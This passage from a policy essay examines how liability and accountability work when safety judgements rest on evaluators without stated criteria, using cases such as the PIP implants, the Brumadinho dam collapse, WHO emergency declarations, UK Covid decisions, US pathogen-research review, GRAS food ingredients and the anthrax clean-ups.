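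The factory in the previous section has a limit of 100 units. Suppose its laboratory carelessly reports 95 units when a careful laboratory would have reported 104, and people downstream fall ill. Because of the limit, their lawyers can simply argue that the laboratory made a mistake, and that without that mistake the water would have failed and the factory would have had to stop the discharge.

If there were no limit, an expert could still show that the laboratory's arithmetic was wrong. But if the laboratory had also written that the water gave "no cause for concern", the victims would have to prove what a competent evaluator would have concluded to show that this opinion was negligent. In England, professionals can often defend themselves by showing that a responsible body of others in their field would have done the same, provided that the practice stands up to logical analysis. In a field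 with no agreed limit, the laboratory would have a good chance of finding a respectable expert who would also have seen no cause for concern at 95, and perhaps at 104.

The victims then have to show that a better opinion would have prevented the harm, which is easy if there is a limit of 100. Without a limit, the factory's manager may honestly testify that he would have carried on at 104 because it sounded much like 95, which would mean that the laboratory's mistake did not cause the harm.

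The factory has a defence too. It hired a qualified laboratory, asked a sensible question and got a reassuring answer. If there had been a limit of 100, a reading of 95 with an uncertainty of 5 should have worried the manager, and a court could ask why he did not order a second test. Without a limit, he could not tell from the report that the result was marginal, so his reliance on it looks reasonable.

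Lawyers can reasonably reply that courts have long judged people without a written standard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the American coast. Working radios would have let the crews hear the forecast, but few tug companies supplied them. The court held the tugs' owners liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution, and that courts must in the end decide what is required.

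An English court went further in a boxing case. Michael Watson suffered brain damage in a 1991 fight, and the ringside doctors could not give him immediate resuscitation. The sport's governing body had medical rules that promoters had to follow, but the rules did not require enough. A digest of *Watson v British Board of Boxing Control* (1999) records that the board's failure to set adequate standards was itself negligent. The board appealed, arguing that it was purely a regulator and that medical help was for the boxers and promoters to arrange, but Insurance Times reported that it lost. Watson was claiming about £1 million, and the board, already in administrative receivership, had no insurance for such a claim. Leaving out a criterion therefore does not always protect an evaluator or regulator from liability.

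In both cases, though, the missing precaution was specific, already available and inexpensive. A judge can decide much more easily that a tug should have a radio than whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster was acceptable, particularly when there is no earlier disaster to compare it with. Many claims also end in a settlement that sets no standard for anyone else.

Stated criteria can also protect careless people. An evaluator that follows an official limit exactly has a strong argument that it took reasonable care, even if the limit was too lax.

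### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved kind. In the European Union, a manufacturer of high-risk medical devices needs approval from a *notified body*. This is an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has designated to check products before sale. The manufacturer chooses the notified body, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company.

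TÜV Rheinland's job was to assess PIP's quality system, the procedures meant to ensure that the implants matched the approved design. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited the factory eight times and announced every visit in advance. It never looked at PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. In 2010 the French authorities discovered the industrial silicone. PIP became insolvent, and patients looked for someone else who could pay.

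Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, arguing that an inspection of the invoices and delivery notes would have shown that PIP was not using approved silicone. A German appeal court rejected her claim. It held that the certifier's work was not meant to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were sufficient as long as there was no suspicion of wrongdoing.

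Germany's highest civil court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the European rules required. In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the EU court held that notified bodies exist to protect medical device users, but that the directive then in force did not generally require them to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. The directive said only that a notified body *may* visit unannounced. TÜV Rheinland and several governments took part in the case, and some of the parties argued that notified bodies should have broad discretion over all of these measures.

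The judges accepted that notified bodies need some discretion, but not unlimited discretion. A notified body must act with all due diligence and be alert. If there is evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, the body must take all the steps necessary to establish whether the certificate can stand. The court did not say how much evidence triggers this duty. The rule is also awkwardly circular, because a certifier that never examines the invoices is less likely to find evidence that would oblige it to examine them.

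The Court of Justice of the European Union left the conditions for compensation to national law. The directive required notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but that did not by itself give patients a right to claim against them. Schmitt lost her case when it returned to Germany later in 2017. But in 2020 the same German court accepted in another PIP case that a notified body can be liable to patients under German law.

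The French courts were more receptive, though not consistently. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, it did so regardless of whether PIP had systematically deceived TÜV Rheinland. An appeal court overturned that judgment in 2015, but France's highest court revived the claims in 2018 and confirmed in May 2023 that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance.

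On 29 January 2026, the Toulon court ordered the company to pay final compensation to 371 women, 341 of them British. Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* reports awards of between €6,000 and €47,000 each. Until then, French courts had ordered only advance payments while doctors assessed the women's condition. The women's lawyer expects further decisions over the following two years.

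Judges in two countries looked at the same certifier, working under the same directive, and disagreed about whether its inspections had been good enough. Part of the difference comes from national liability law, so the rulings are not fully comparable. But a rule requiring unannounced visits at fixed intervals would have left the judges much less to disagree about. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires notified bodies to carry out unannounced audits at least once every five years and to test samples.

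### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho in Brazil collapsed and killed 270 people. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. The dam held back tailings, the wet, sandy waste left from processing ore. It had been out of use for several years, and two declarations of its stability were signed in 2018.

The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German company separate from TÜV Rheinland, issued both, in June and September. On the official form, the engineer attested the dam's stability in accordance with the 2010 law on dam safety and the mining agency's orders. This one-sentence attestation was based on calculations of the *safety factor*, the strength of the dam divided by the load on it. At a factor of 1, the dam is on the point of failing.

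Engineers calculate the safety factor for more than one situation. In the drained case, water can escape from the tailings as they shift, and Brazil's technical standard required a factor of at least 1.5 in normal operation. In the undrained case, the water is trapped, and loose tailings can suddenly lose their strength and flow like a liquid. TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09 for this case, meaning that the dam was only 9 percent stronger than it needed to be to stand.

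The Brazilian rules then in force set no minimum for the undrained case, so whether 1.09 was enough was left to the engineer's judgement. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3, and TÜV SÜD's engineers knew the figure. The firm signed even though one of them had told colleagues, in a May 2018 email that investigators later found, that the result would probably be below 1.3, that the firm strictly could not sign in that case, and that Vale would press them to do so.

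In its first public statement after the fatal collapse, Vale cited the two declarations and said that the safety factor was above the reference value in the Brazilian standard. This was arguable for the drained case, but an expert panel concluded later that year that the dam failed because the tailings liquefied. Vale, which owned the risk, was relying on the judgement of its evaluator, TÜV SÜD. TÜV SÜD has maintained that its declarations complied with the law, but the rules it relied on gave no reference value for liquefaction.

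Later in 2019, Brazil's mining agency set a minimum of 1.3 for the undrained case. The dam would have failed its review by a wide margin under that rule. But the lack of a minimum does not fully explain the deaths. The engineers had a figure in mind and signed anyway, which suggests that pressure from the client mattered at least as much. A fixed minimum might also have shifted that pressure to the strength the engineers assumed for the tailings, since the safety factor depends on it. But somebody would have had to defend that assumption, and an official could have rejected 1.09 without expertise in soil mechanics.

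Vale has paid by far the most. In February 2021 it agreed to settle with the state of Minas Gerais and public prosecutors for about 37.7 billion reais, then around $7 billion. The criminal case has moved much more slowly. In January 2020, state prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, 11 from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD, and charged both companies with environmental crimes. The case later moved to the federal courts, and parts of it had to start again. A federal court in Belo Horizonte scheduled hearings from February 2026 to May 2027, so a verdict on that timetable would come more than eight years after the collapse.

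Relatives of the victims have also taken legal action in Germany, where TÜV SÜD has its headquarters. In October 2019 several of them and two non-governmental organisations filed a criminal complaint, and prosecutors in Munich opened an investigation. The town of Brumadinho and relatives of an engineer who died brought a civil claim, and a Munich court held the first hearing in September 2021. A central dispute is whether TÜV SÜD was allowed to sign the dam's stability declaration with a safety factor of 1.09, so the court may have to set the criterion that the rules left out.

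### When a public authority has to state its criteria

Victims often find it hard to get damages from a public authority that failed to prevent harm. In the Kansas Court of Appeals' *Roe v Kansas Dept Of SRS*, the state owed its duty to investigate reports of child abuse to the public at large, and the agency owed a duty to an individual only if it took one on through its own acts or promises. But people can also ask a court to review whether an authority made its decision lawfully, and in these cases judges sometimes insist on a stated criterion.

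In *Hornsby v. Allen* (1964), Mrs Hornsby said that Atlanta had refused her a licence to sell alcohol without giving a reason, even though she met all the requirements. She also alleged that the city granted licences only with the approval of an alderman from the district concerned. A federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, held that refusing a licence in this way could violate the constitutional right to due process. If the trial court found that the city had no "ascertainable standards", it had to bar the city from refusing licences under that system until the city set some.

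The ruling would not have given Mrs Hornsby a licence, and the city could have adopted strict standards and refused her again. It did not say how precise the standards must be. Later Supreme Court cases made clear that due process protects only certain interests, so an applicant must first show that one of them is at stake. The constitutional rule applies to the government, not to a private company that chooses its own evaluator. The rule would also be difficult to apply to a formally voluntary arrangement, such as the US government's testing of AI models before release.

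The UK Supreme Court dealt with a secret criterion in *Lumba* (2011). The Home Office had a published policy that favoured releasing foreign prisoners at the end of their sentences while it arranged to deport them. From April 2006 to September 2008, officials instead applied an unpublished policy of detaining nearly all of them. The court held by six to three that this made the detention of two of these men unlawful. Lord Dyson reasoned that people need to know the policy officials are applying to them so that they can argue their case and challenge the result.

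Each man received only £1 in damages, because the Home Office could lawfully have detained him under the published policy and would certainly have done so. An authority can therefore lose on the principle and pay very little. *Lumba* also concerned a policy that existed, whereas in a 2021 case the Supreme Court rejected any general duty on ministers to issue policies that remove uncertainty from the law. An authority that hides its criterion is thus in more legal danger than one that never worked one out, which gives authorities an odd incentive not to develop criteria.

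European law comes closest to addressing the delegation of a safety judgement, although the leading case concerns scrap metal. In the 1950s, the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, had two bodies set up under private law run a scheme to even out scrap prices. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the payments demanded from it, and in *Meroni v High Authority* (1958) the Court of Justice annulled the High Authority's decision. The Court held that a public authority may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can check their use against objective criteria it has set. It may not delegate a wide discretion, because the delegate's choices would then replace its own, bringing about "an actual transfer of responsibility".

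That describes deferral without a criterion well, but the doctrine only limits what EU institutions can delegate, and the court has relaxed it. In 2014 the court allowed an EU financial agency to restrict certain kinds of trading in an emergency, because the legislation set conditions and courts could review the agency's decisions. *Meroni* also concerns transfers of legal power, and an authority that asks for advice and always follows it has not formally transferred any.

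Judges are generally reluctant to question such arrangements when the subject is technical. In 2026, the operators of Oxford, Biggin Hill and Farnborough airports challenged Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) over civilian flights at RAF Northolt, a military airfield that competes with them. They argued that the CAA's safety assessment was irrational. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Plane sailing for the Civil Aviation Authority in judicial review challenge*, they also argued that the CAA had unlawfully delegated its responsibility for civil aviation safety to the military regulator or to a group the two regulators had formed. The High Court dismissed the claim on every ground. The law firm CMS, in *High Court upholds CAA's safety assessment of civil aviation operations*, sees the judgment as a sign of how unwilling courts are to intervene in expert regulators' decisions.

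## Public health decisions referred to expert panels

Health authorities ask expert panels whether an outbreak is an international emergency, whether an experiment is too dangerous to fund, and whether a new ingredient is safe to eat. The panels seldom have the power to decide, but the authorities often present the outcome as the experts' conclusion. The published criteria for the World Health Organization (WHO)'s emergency declarations and for Britain's Covid-19 restrictions were vague, but anyone could find out who had decided. The American systems for dangerous pathogen research and for new food ingredients have a true accountability gap. Outsiders often could not learn how anyone had judged the risk acceptable, and sometimes could not learn whether anyone had made that judgement.

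### WHO emergency declarations

The International Health Regulations bind almost every country in the world. They allow WHO's Director-General to declare a *public health emergency of international concern*. This is an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. Before deciding, the Director-General consults an Emergency Committee of outside experts. Article 12 lists what the Director-General must consider:

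- information from the country concerned;
- a questionnaire annexed to the Regulations;
- the committee's advice;
- scientific principles and the available evidence;
- the risks to human health, of international spread, and of interference with international traffic.

Article 12 gives these factors no weights and sets no threshold, so the list is not a criterion, though people easily mistake it for one. The questionnaire is more precise. A country must notify WHO if it answers yes to any two of four questions: whether the event has a serious impact on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it is likely to spread internationally, and whether it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. But the Regulations have no similar rule for declaring an emergency once WHO has been notified, and Article 49 leaves that decision to the Director-General.

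In August 2018 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak in the east of the country. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, convened the committee four times, in October 2018 and in April, June and July 2019 (WHO, 2019). The first three times, it advised against declaring an international emergency and he agreed. In April the committee saw no added benefit in a declaration. By June infected travellers had carried the virus into Uganda. The acting chair said that the outbreak was an emergency for the region but did not meet all the criteria for an international one. Members also feared that a declaration would prompt other governments to restrict travel and trade, which would make the outbreak harder to fight.

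These fears may have been justified, but they concern the effects of a declaration, while the definition mainly concerns the event itself. The committee's task under the Regulations was to judge how serious the danger was, but it was partly considering what to do about it.

On 14 July 2019, doctors confirmed a case in Goma, a city of almost two million people on the Rwandan border. On 17 July, the committee changed its advice and Tedros declared an emergency. By then about 2,500 people had caught the disease and more than 1,600 had died. In a press release that day, CDC (2019), the American public health agency, supported the "decision by the International Health Regulations Emergency Committee" to declare the emergency. The committee had no power to declare one, but the mistake is easy to understand because Tedros had followed its advice all four times.

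In *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020) studied the committees' public explanations for nine events. They found that the committees often interpreted the definition of a public health emergency of international concern vaguely and inconsistently, and often failed to explain which parts of it an event had met.

In 2022 WHO declared mpox, then called monkeypox, an international emergency although its advisory committee had not agreed on one. In June, with 3,040 reported cases in 47 countries, the committee had agreed by consensus that the outbreak was not an international emergency. When it met again on 21 July, there were more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories, and five people had died. This time the members could not agree, Tedros said at a press conference (WHO, 2022). The European Conservative's *WHO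 Declares Monkeypox a Public Health Emergency* gives the split as nine to six against a declaration.

Tedros declared the emergency anyway, on 23 July. He addressed each Article 12 factor. The virus had spread rapidly to many countries that had not seen it before, and he thought the outbreak met the definition. The committee had not reached a consensus, and many scientific questions remained unanswered. WHO rated the risk as moderate worldwide but high in Europe. According to EATG's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency after expert panel fails to reach consensus* (2022), no earlier declaration had gone ahead without the panel's endorsement.

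Reasonable people could disagree when applying the same five factors to mpox, as fifteen experts did. But critics knew that Tedros had made the decision and why, and they could read the committee's arguments on both sides. The possible consequences for him were modest because he had won his second and final term in May 2022. WHO's member states could question him at their annual assembly but could no longer refuse to reappoint him.

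Amendments in force since 19 September 2025, which the United States rejected, add a higher level of alarm, the *pandemic emergency*. This is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that has spread widely in several countries, exceeds the capacity of their health systems and causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. It must also require rapid, equitable and enhanced international action. The Director-General again decides after hearing from the committee. The amendments set no numerical threshold for "high risk" or "substantial". However, member states asked WHO, in the resolution accompanying the World Health Assembly's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, to develop a risk assessment approach for these decisions and regularly review it with member states. That could help future committees weigh the factors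 more consistently.

### British Covid-19 decisions

During the Covid-19 pandemic, British ministers took their scientific questions to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). Its co-chairs were the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty. SAGE estimated how fast the virus was spreading and what different restrictions might achieve. Ministers chose the restrictions, and the health secretary made the regulations that gave them legal force in England.

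The UK government published two sets of criteria in the spring of 2020. On 16 April it announced five tests for easing the lockdown. One required the infection rate to fall to "manageable levels", but the government did not say what rate was manageable. On 10 May the prime minister, Boris Johnson, introduced five alert levels. Level 1 meant the virus was no longer known to be present in the UK, and level 5 meant it could overwhelm the health service. Johnson said the level would depend mainly on the number of cases and on R, the average number of people each infected person infects. The government did not publish a formula for turning these figures into a level. A new body, the Joint Biosecurity Centre, would recommend the level, and the chief medical officers of the four UK nations would have to agree.

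The alert level did not control policy. The government's chart paired level 4 with the existing restrictions and level 3 with a gradual relaxation. On 1 June, with the country still at level 4, England let groups of six meet outdoors and some primary school pupils return to class. The chief medical officers did not lower the level to 3 until 19 June. Ministers may have had good reasons for not waiting, but they could not attribute their decision to the alert level.

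Ministers often gave the impression that scientists had made the decisions. They repeatedly said that they were "following the science", although no estimate of infections can settle how much schooling a country should give up to save a given number of lives. Whitty later told the public inquiry that he and Vallance had at first welcomed the phrase as a sign that the government took science seriously, but that it soon became a millstone round their necks. The claim was also hard to check, because the government did not publish a list of SAGE's participants until May 2020, or the first large batch of minutes until the end of that month.

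The minutes let people compare the advice with the decision. On 21 September 2020 SAGE advised ministers to consider several measures, including a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown. The next day Johnson announced milder measures, such as a 10 p.m. closing time for pubs. The government published the minutes on 12 October, and on 13 October the opposition leader, Keir Starmer, called for a circuit-breaker and accused Johnson of no longer following the scientific advice. A second national lockdown began in England on 5 November. The government had still not published a criterion, but once people could read the advice, ministers had to defend their decision as their own.

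The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its Module 2 report, *Core decision-making and political governance*, on 20 November 2025. Hallett concluded that the UK's four governments had done "too little, too late". She cited modelling in which a lockdown on 16 March 2020, a week before the actual one, would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, 48 percent of the first-wave total. That figure depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved, and many were already staying at home before the lockdown began.

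Hallett praised SAGE for producing high-quality advice very quickly, but found the advice less effective because ministers had not clearly stated their objectives. Scientists can estimate how far a measure will reduce infections, but without a criterion from ministers they cannot say whether that is enough. The answer depends on whether the aim is to suppress the virus or only to keep hospitals running.

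A public inquiry in Britain cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability. Johnson had left office in 2022 for other reasons, so the main consequence for him was public criticism, which Bovens counts as a real one. He gave evidence for two days and had to explain his choices. It was clear that ministers had made the decisions, though witnesses disagreed about whether they were good ones.

### American research on enhanced pathogens

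In 2012 two research teams published experiments in which they altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch respiratory diseases much as people do. Such work can reveal which mutations to look for in nature, but it could also start a pandemic if the altered virus escaped or someone misused the results.

The US government paused funding for some of this research in 2014. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review system called "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight" (P3CO). A funding agency, in practice the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had to refer a proposal to a departmental review group if the research was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". The group assessed the risks, the benefits and the laboratory's ability to work safely, and made a non-binding recommendation.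 The agency then decided whether to fund the research.

The group had eight published criteria, including sound science, the lack of an equally effective but less risky method, and a laboratory with a demonstrated capacity to do the work safely. A reviewer could find that a proposal failed one of these. But the central criterion required only that the risks be "justified" in comparison with the potential benefits to society, which restated the question the group was supposed to answer.

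Experts also disagree about the benefits. For *High Risk Research* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, interviewed eight specialists. Seven said that this kind of research had advanced scientific knowledge, but the eight split four to four on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. The choice of reviewers therefore matters, because a panel of the four who said it had helped would probably find more proposals justified than a panel of the other four.

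The department kept the reviewers' names secret. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), it also did not disclose their qualifications, so auditors could not assess whether the group had the right expertise. Nor did it explain publicly how the group applied the eight criteria. Officials wanted secrecy because some staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in such research, and because competitors could steal applicants' ideas. GAO accepted these concerns, but thought the department could describe the reviewers' expertise and methods without naming anyone or revealing a proposal.

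GAO found a more basic problem in the rule for referring proposals. The group could review only what a funding agency sent it, and nobody had defined the rule's phrase "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people might read it as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". Department officials conceded that the phrase was open to interpretation. NIH officials called the referral criteria well defined, although the NIH institute that funds most of this research had written its own guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases.

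NIH had referred only three proposals to the group by September 2022 and four by July 2025. Three of the four went ahead only after changes or the removal of some experiments, and the fourth received no funding. GAO checked the two projects that NIH had funded after a review and found that the grant conditions matched the group's recommendations. The review therefore seems to have had some effect on the proposals it covered, but outsiders could not tell how many others it should have covered.

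The best-known disputed project never went to the group. NIH funded the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance to study bat coronaviruses. Officials decided that the project fell outside the framework because nobody had shown that these viruses infected humans, and because they did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to people. After the researchers reported building hybrid viruses, NIH added a grant condition requiring them to stop work on any hybrid that grew faster than the original virus by more than a set amount.

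Members of Congress later questioned NIH officials repeatedly about this grant, and much of the questioning became an argument over what counted as dangerous research. Neither side could show that the other was wrong, because the referral rule had no agreed meaning. In September 2023 the department barred the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which had received part of the grant, from federal funding for ten years. In January 2025 it barred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years, citing failures that included a progress report filed almost two years late. These penalties were for breaking the conditions of the grant and did not settle whether the project should have gone to the review group.

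P3CO therefore had an accountability gap, even though the law was clear about who decided. A funding agency could defend a grant by pointing to the expert review, but the experts were anonymous and had only made a recommendation. Congress had eight headings but could not see how anyone had applied them. According to GAO, as of December 2025 the department had still not carried out the recommendations to define the referral rule and explain the review.

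By then the government had suspended the research in question under an order President Trump issued in May 2025. The replacement rules, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), followed on 20 July 2026. The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. Work that only might have such an outcome goes to a new "independent third-party review body".

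| | 2017 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Research that needs review | "Reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pathogen, with no definition | Has the potential for a listed outcome, defined as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the view of relevant experts |
| Review criteria | Eight, published | The review body writes its own |
| Reviewers | Secret | The body must provide their names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest |
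| Result | Non-binding recommendation to the funding agency | Recommendation to the funding agency |
| Regular public report by the reviewers | None required | Yearly, on the recommendations made |

The new policy addresses several of GAO's complaints, but the criteria are now less certain than before. The review body must decide whether a proposal has a "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome or only a potential for one, and the government may not fund proposals with a substantial risk. The policy sets no numerical threshold between the two, so the body's own criteria will in effect determine what the ban covers. The policy requires the body to develop these criteria but does not expressly require it to publish them. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the vague wording could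 complicate the rules.

The fast-track procedure is circular. An agency head may request a quick review for an emergency or a critical national security need, but only if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks. The agency must therefore judge the balance of risks and benefits itself before it asks the reviewers to judge it.

The funding agencies also set up the "third-party" body that advises them, and its members may include government officials. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, but the policy sets no penalty for a careless recommendation or a funding agency's poor decision. The agencies had until 18 October 2026 to establish the body and until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026) gives mid-November as the policy's expected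 start date. The earlier suspension continues until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review system is in place.

### Food ingredients

American law sets a safety standard for new food ingredients. Since 1958, a company has needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a food additive, unless the substance is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) by qualified experts for its intended use. FDA regulations define "safe" as a reasonable certainty among competent scientists that the substance is not harmful. To qualify as GRAS, a new ingredient needs scientific evidence as strong as that required to approve an additive.

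But the company that wants to sell the ingredient may decide for itself that the ingredient meets this standard. It can ask its own employees, a consultant, or a panel of experts that it has chosen and paid. It can then send the FDA a voluntary notice explaining its conclusion, and the FDA may reply that it has no questions. If FDA staff raise doubts, the company can withdraw the notice and still sell the ingredient, as long as it remains convinced the ingredient is safe.

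In its 2010 report *Food Safety* (GAO-10-246), GAO concluded that this system did not ensure the safety of all new GRAS ingredients. The FDA generally had no information about decisions that companies did not report. It had not issued guidance on how companies should document their decisions or avoid conflicts of interest among their experts, and it did not check whether companies did the work properly. GAO recommended that the FDA find a way to require at least basic information about every decision, such as the substance's identity and intended uses.

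*Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food Determined to Be Generally Recognized as Safe* (Neltner et al., *JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2013) classified who made the safety decision in all 451 notices that companies voluntarily sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made 22.4 percent of the decisions, and an employee of a consulting firm selected by the manufacturer made 13.3 percent. Expert panels made the other 64.3 percent. The manufacturer or its consulting firm picked every panel, and none was a standing panel chosen by an independent party.

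The 290 panels averaged 3.5 members. One person served on 128 of them, or 44 percent. More than three quarters of the panels, 225 in all, included at least one of the ten busiest experts. An expert who depends on companies for repeat work has a reason to avoid becoming known for unfavourable judgements.

The study does not show that any of the ingredients was harmful. A small field may have few qualified toxicologists, and an honest one could easily serve on many panels. But the study covered only decisions that companies had chosen to report. Companies that expected difficult questions from the FDA had a reason not to notify it, so the unreported decisions may well be worse.

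In 2022 nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lendil dish from Daily Harvest, a meal delivery company, and 133 of them went to hospital. The company identified tara flour, made from the seeds of a South American tree, as the cause. In May 2024 the FDA announced that tara flour did not meet the "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) standard. The standard had existed for more than sixty years, but the FDA applied it to tara flour only after people fell ill.

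GRAS has a better criterion than P3CO but a more serious gap. The company is legally responsible for its decision, and its customers can sue. But if the company does not tell the FDA, no public body can question the decision before the ingredient reaches consumers. The secrecy also conflicts with the standard, since scientists can hardly "generally recognise" that a substance is safe if they do not know it is being used.

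Consumer and environmental groups argued in court that the FDA had unlawfully handed over its safety duties to private companies. A federal judge in New York rejected the argument in *Center for Food Safety v. Becerra* (2021) and upheld the voluntary system.

Political pressure has since had more effect than the lawsuit. In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to explore ending companies' freedom to decide that an ingredient is GRAS without telling the agency. That September the government's regulatory agenda included a proposed rule to make GRAS notices compulsory, with exceptions for some ingredients, such as those that had already received a "no questions" letter. The FDA would also keep a public inventory of the notices.

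Compulsory notices would let the FDA and the public see each decision, without any change to the 1958 standard. Companies could still choose their own experts. The FDA would also need enough staff to read the notices, because otherwise people might take its silence as approval.

### The FDA's Covid-19 vaccine requirements

In an emergency, the FDA may authorise an unapproved medical product under a vague standard. It must be reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. On 23 August 2020 the FDA used this power for blood plasma from people who had recovered from Covid-19. Announcing the decision, FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn greatly overstated how many lives the treatment would save, and he apologised the next day. Critics suspected political pressure because the Republican convention was about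 to begin. The FDA had not published a specific evidence requirement in advance, so nobody could use one to check whether the critics were right.

In June 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration announced that a vaccine should reduce Covid-19 cases by at least 50 percent in a placebo-controlled trial, and that the lower end of the confidence interval should be above 30 percent. A small trial could produce an estimate of 50 percent largely by luck, but its confidence interval would be wide, so the vaccine would fail the second requirement.

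On 6 October, before any of the large American trials had reported results, the FDA published further guidance on emergency authorisation. The agency asked for at least half of the participants to be followed for at least two months after their final dose. It also asked for enough severe cases to show whether the vaccine might make the disease worse, and suggested that five in the placebo group would generally be sufficient.

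The White House had objected to the two-month requirement, which made an authorisation before the presidential election on 3 November very unlikely. While White House clearance of the guidance was pending, the FDA included the requirements in documents for a public meeting of its vaccine advisers, and the White House cleared the guidance the same day. President Trump called the new rules a "political hit job" on Twitter.

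The guidance was not legally binding, and the FDA had already told the vaccine companies what it expected, so publication mainly affected everyone else. Doctors and journalists could now check an application against the requirements, and a political appointee who wanted to authorise a vaccine without two months of follow-up would have had to override a public document. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, announced on 16 October that the company would not apply before the third week of November, when it expected to have the safety data. The guidance may not have been the only reason. Pfizer also needed the public to trust its vaccine, and in September it had joined eight other companies in a pledge not to seek approval too early.

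Pfizer announced its first trial results on 9 November and applied for authorisation on 20 November. Its final analysis put the vaccine's efficacy at 95 percent, far above the FDA's 50 percent minimum, so the FDA never had to apply its threshold to a close case. On 10 December the FDA's outside advisers voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks for people aged 16 and over. Some of those who voted no objected mainly to the limited data on 16- and 17-year-olds. The FDA authorised the vaccine the next day.

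The published requirements may also have caused harm by delaying the vaccine. Pfizer waited 11 days between its first results and its application, partly to complete the safety follow-up, at a time when Covid-19 was killing more than 1,000 Americans a day. Britain's regulator authorised the same vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the FDA. Americans who think the FDA was too cautious can identify the published requirement they object to and ask the officials who wrote it to defend it.

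## Deciding that it is safe after an accident or attack

A fire chief at a burning train has hours to decide what counts as safe, whereas the FDA had months to write down what it wanted from a vaccine. The chief may never have dealt with the chemical in the tanks, and the people who understand it usually work for someone else, often the company that had the accident. Residents want to go home, businesses are losing money, and everyone is waiting for an official to announce that the danger is over. Accepting an expert's conclusion is then natural and often right. But the official may have no time to ask what the conclusion is based on, and an inquiry has to work that out afterwards.

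### The anthrax buildings

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. Spores leaked out when sorting machines squeezed the envelopes, and postal centres, newsrooms and Senate offices became contaminated. Anthrax spores can survive for decades, so the owners could not just close the buildings and wait for the spores to die.

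Private companies cleaned the media buildings, while government agencies led the work at the Capitol and the post offices. The National Research Council's *Reopening Public Facilities After a Biological Attack* (2005) noted that a different body controlled each site, and that the public trusted what some decision makers said about safety more than what others said.

Before people could return, somebody had to decide how many spores could remain, and no agency had a health-based limit. For most poisons, toxicologists would start from a curve relating dose to illness, but most of the data on inhaled anthrax came from animals. Two of the people who died, a New York hospital worker and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut, had no known contact with the letters, so very small doses may have been enough to kill them.

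At the large postal centres, officials turned to an environmental clearance committee, a group of scientists and public health specialists separate from the people doing the clean-up. The committee reviewed the records of the fumigation and the tests that followed, and advised whether the building was fit for use. After the fumigation, workers wiped, swabbed or vacuumed surfaces, and a laboratory tried to grow anthrax from the samples. The criterion for clearance came to be "no growth on any sample".

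This rule had advantages. Officials adopted it before they had the final results, anyone could check a verdict against it, and postal workers who had lost two colleagues at the Brentwood centre in Washington could understand it. But it was slow and expensive to satisfy. Brentwood closed in October 2001 and reopened in December 2003, and the Hamilton, New Jersey, centre stayed shut until March 2005. The Congressional Research Service's *Anthrax-Contaminated Facilities* cites a cost of more than $200 million for the postal buildings alone.

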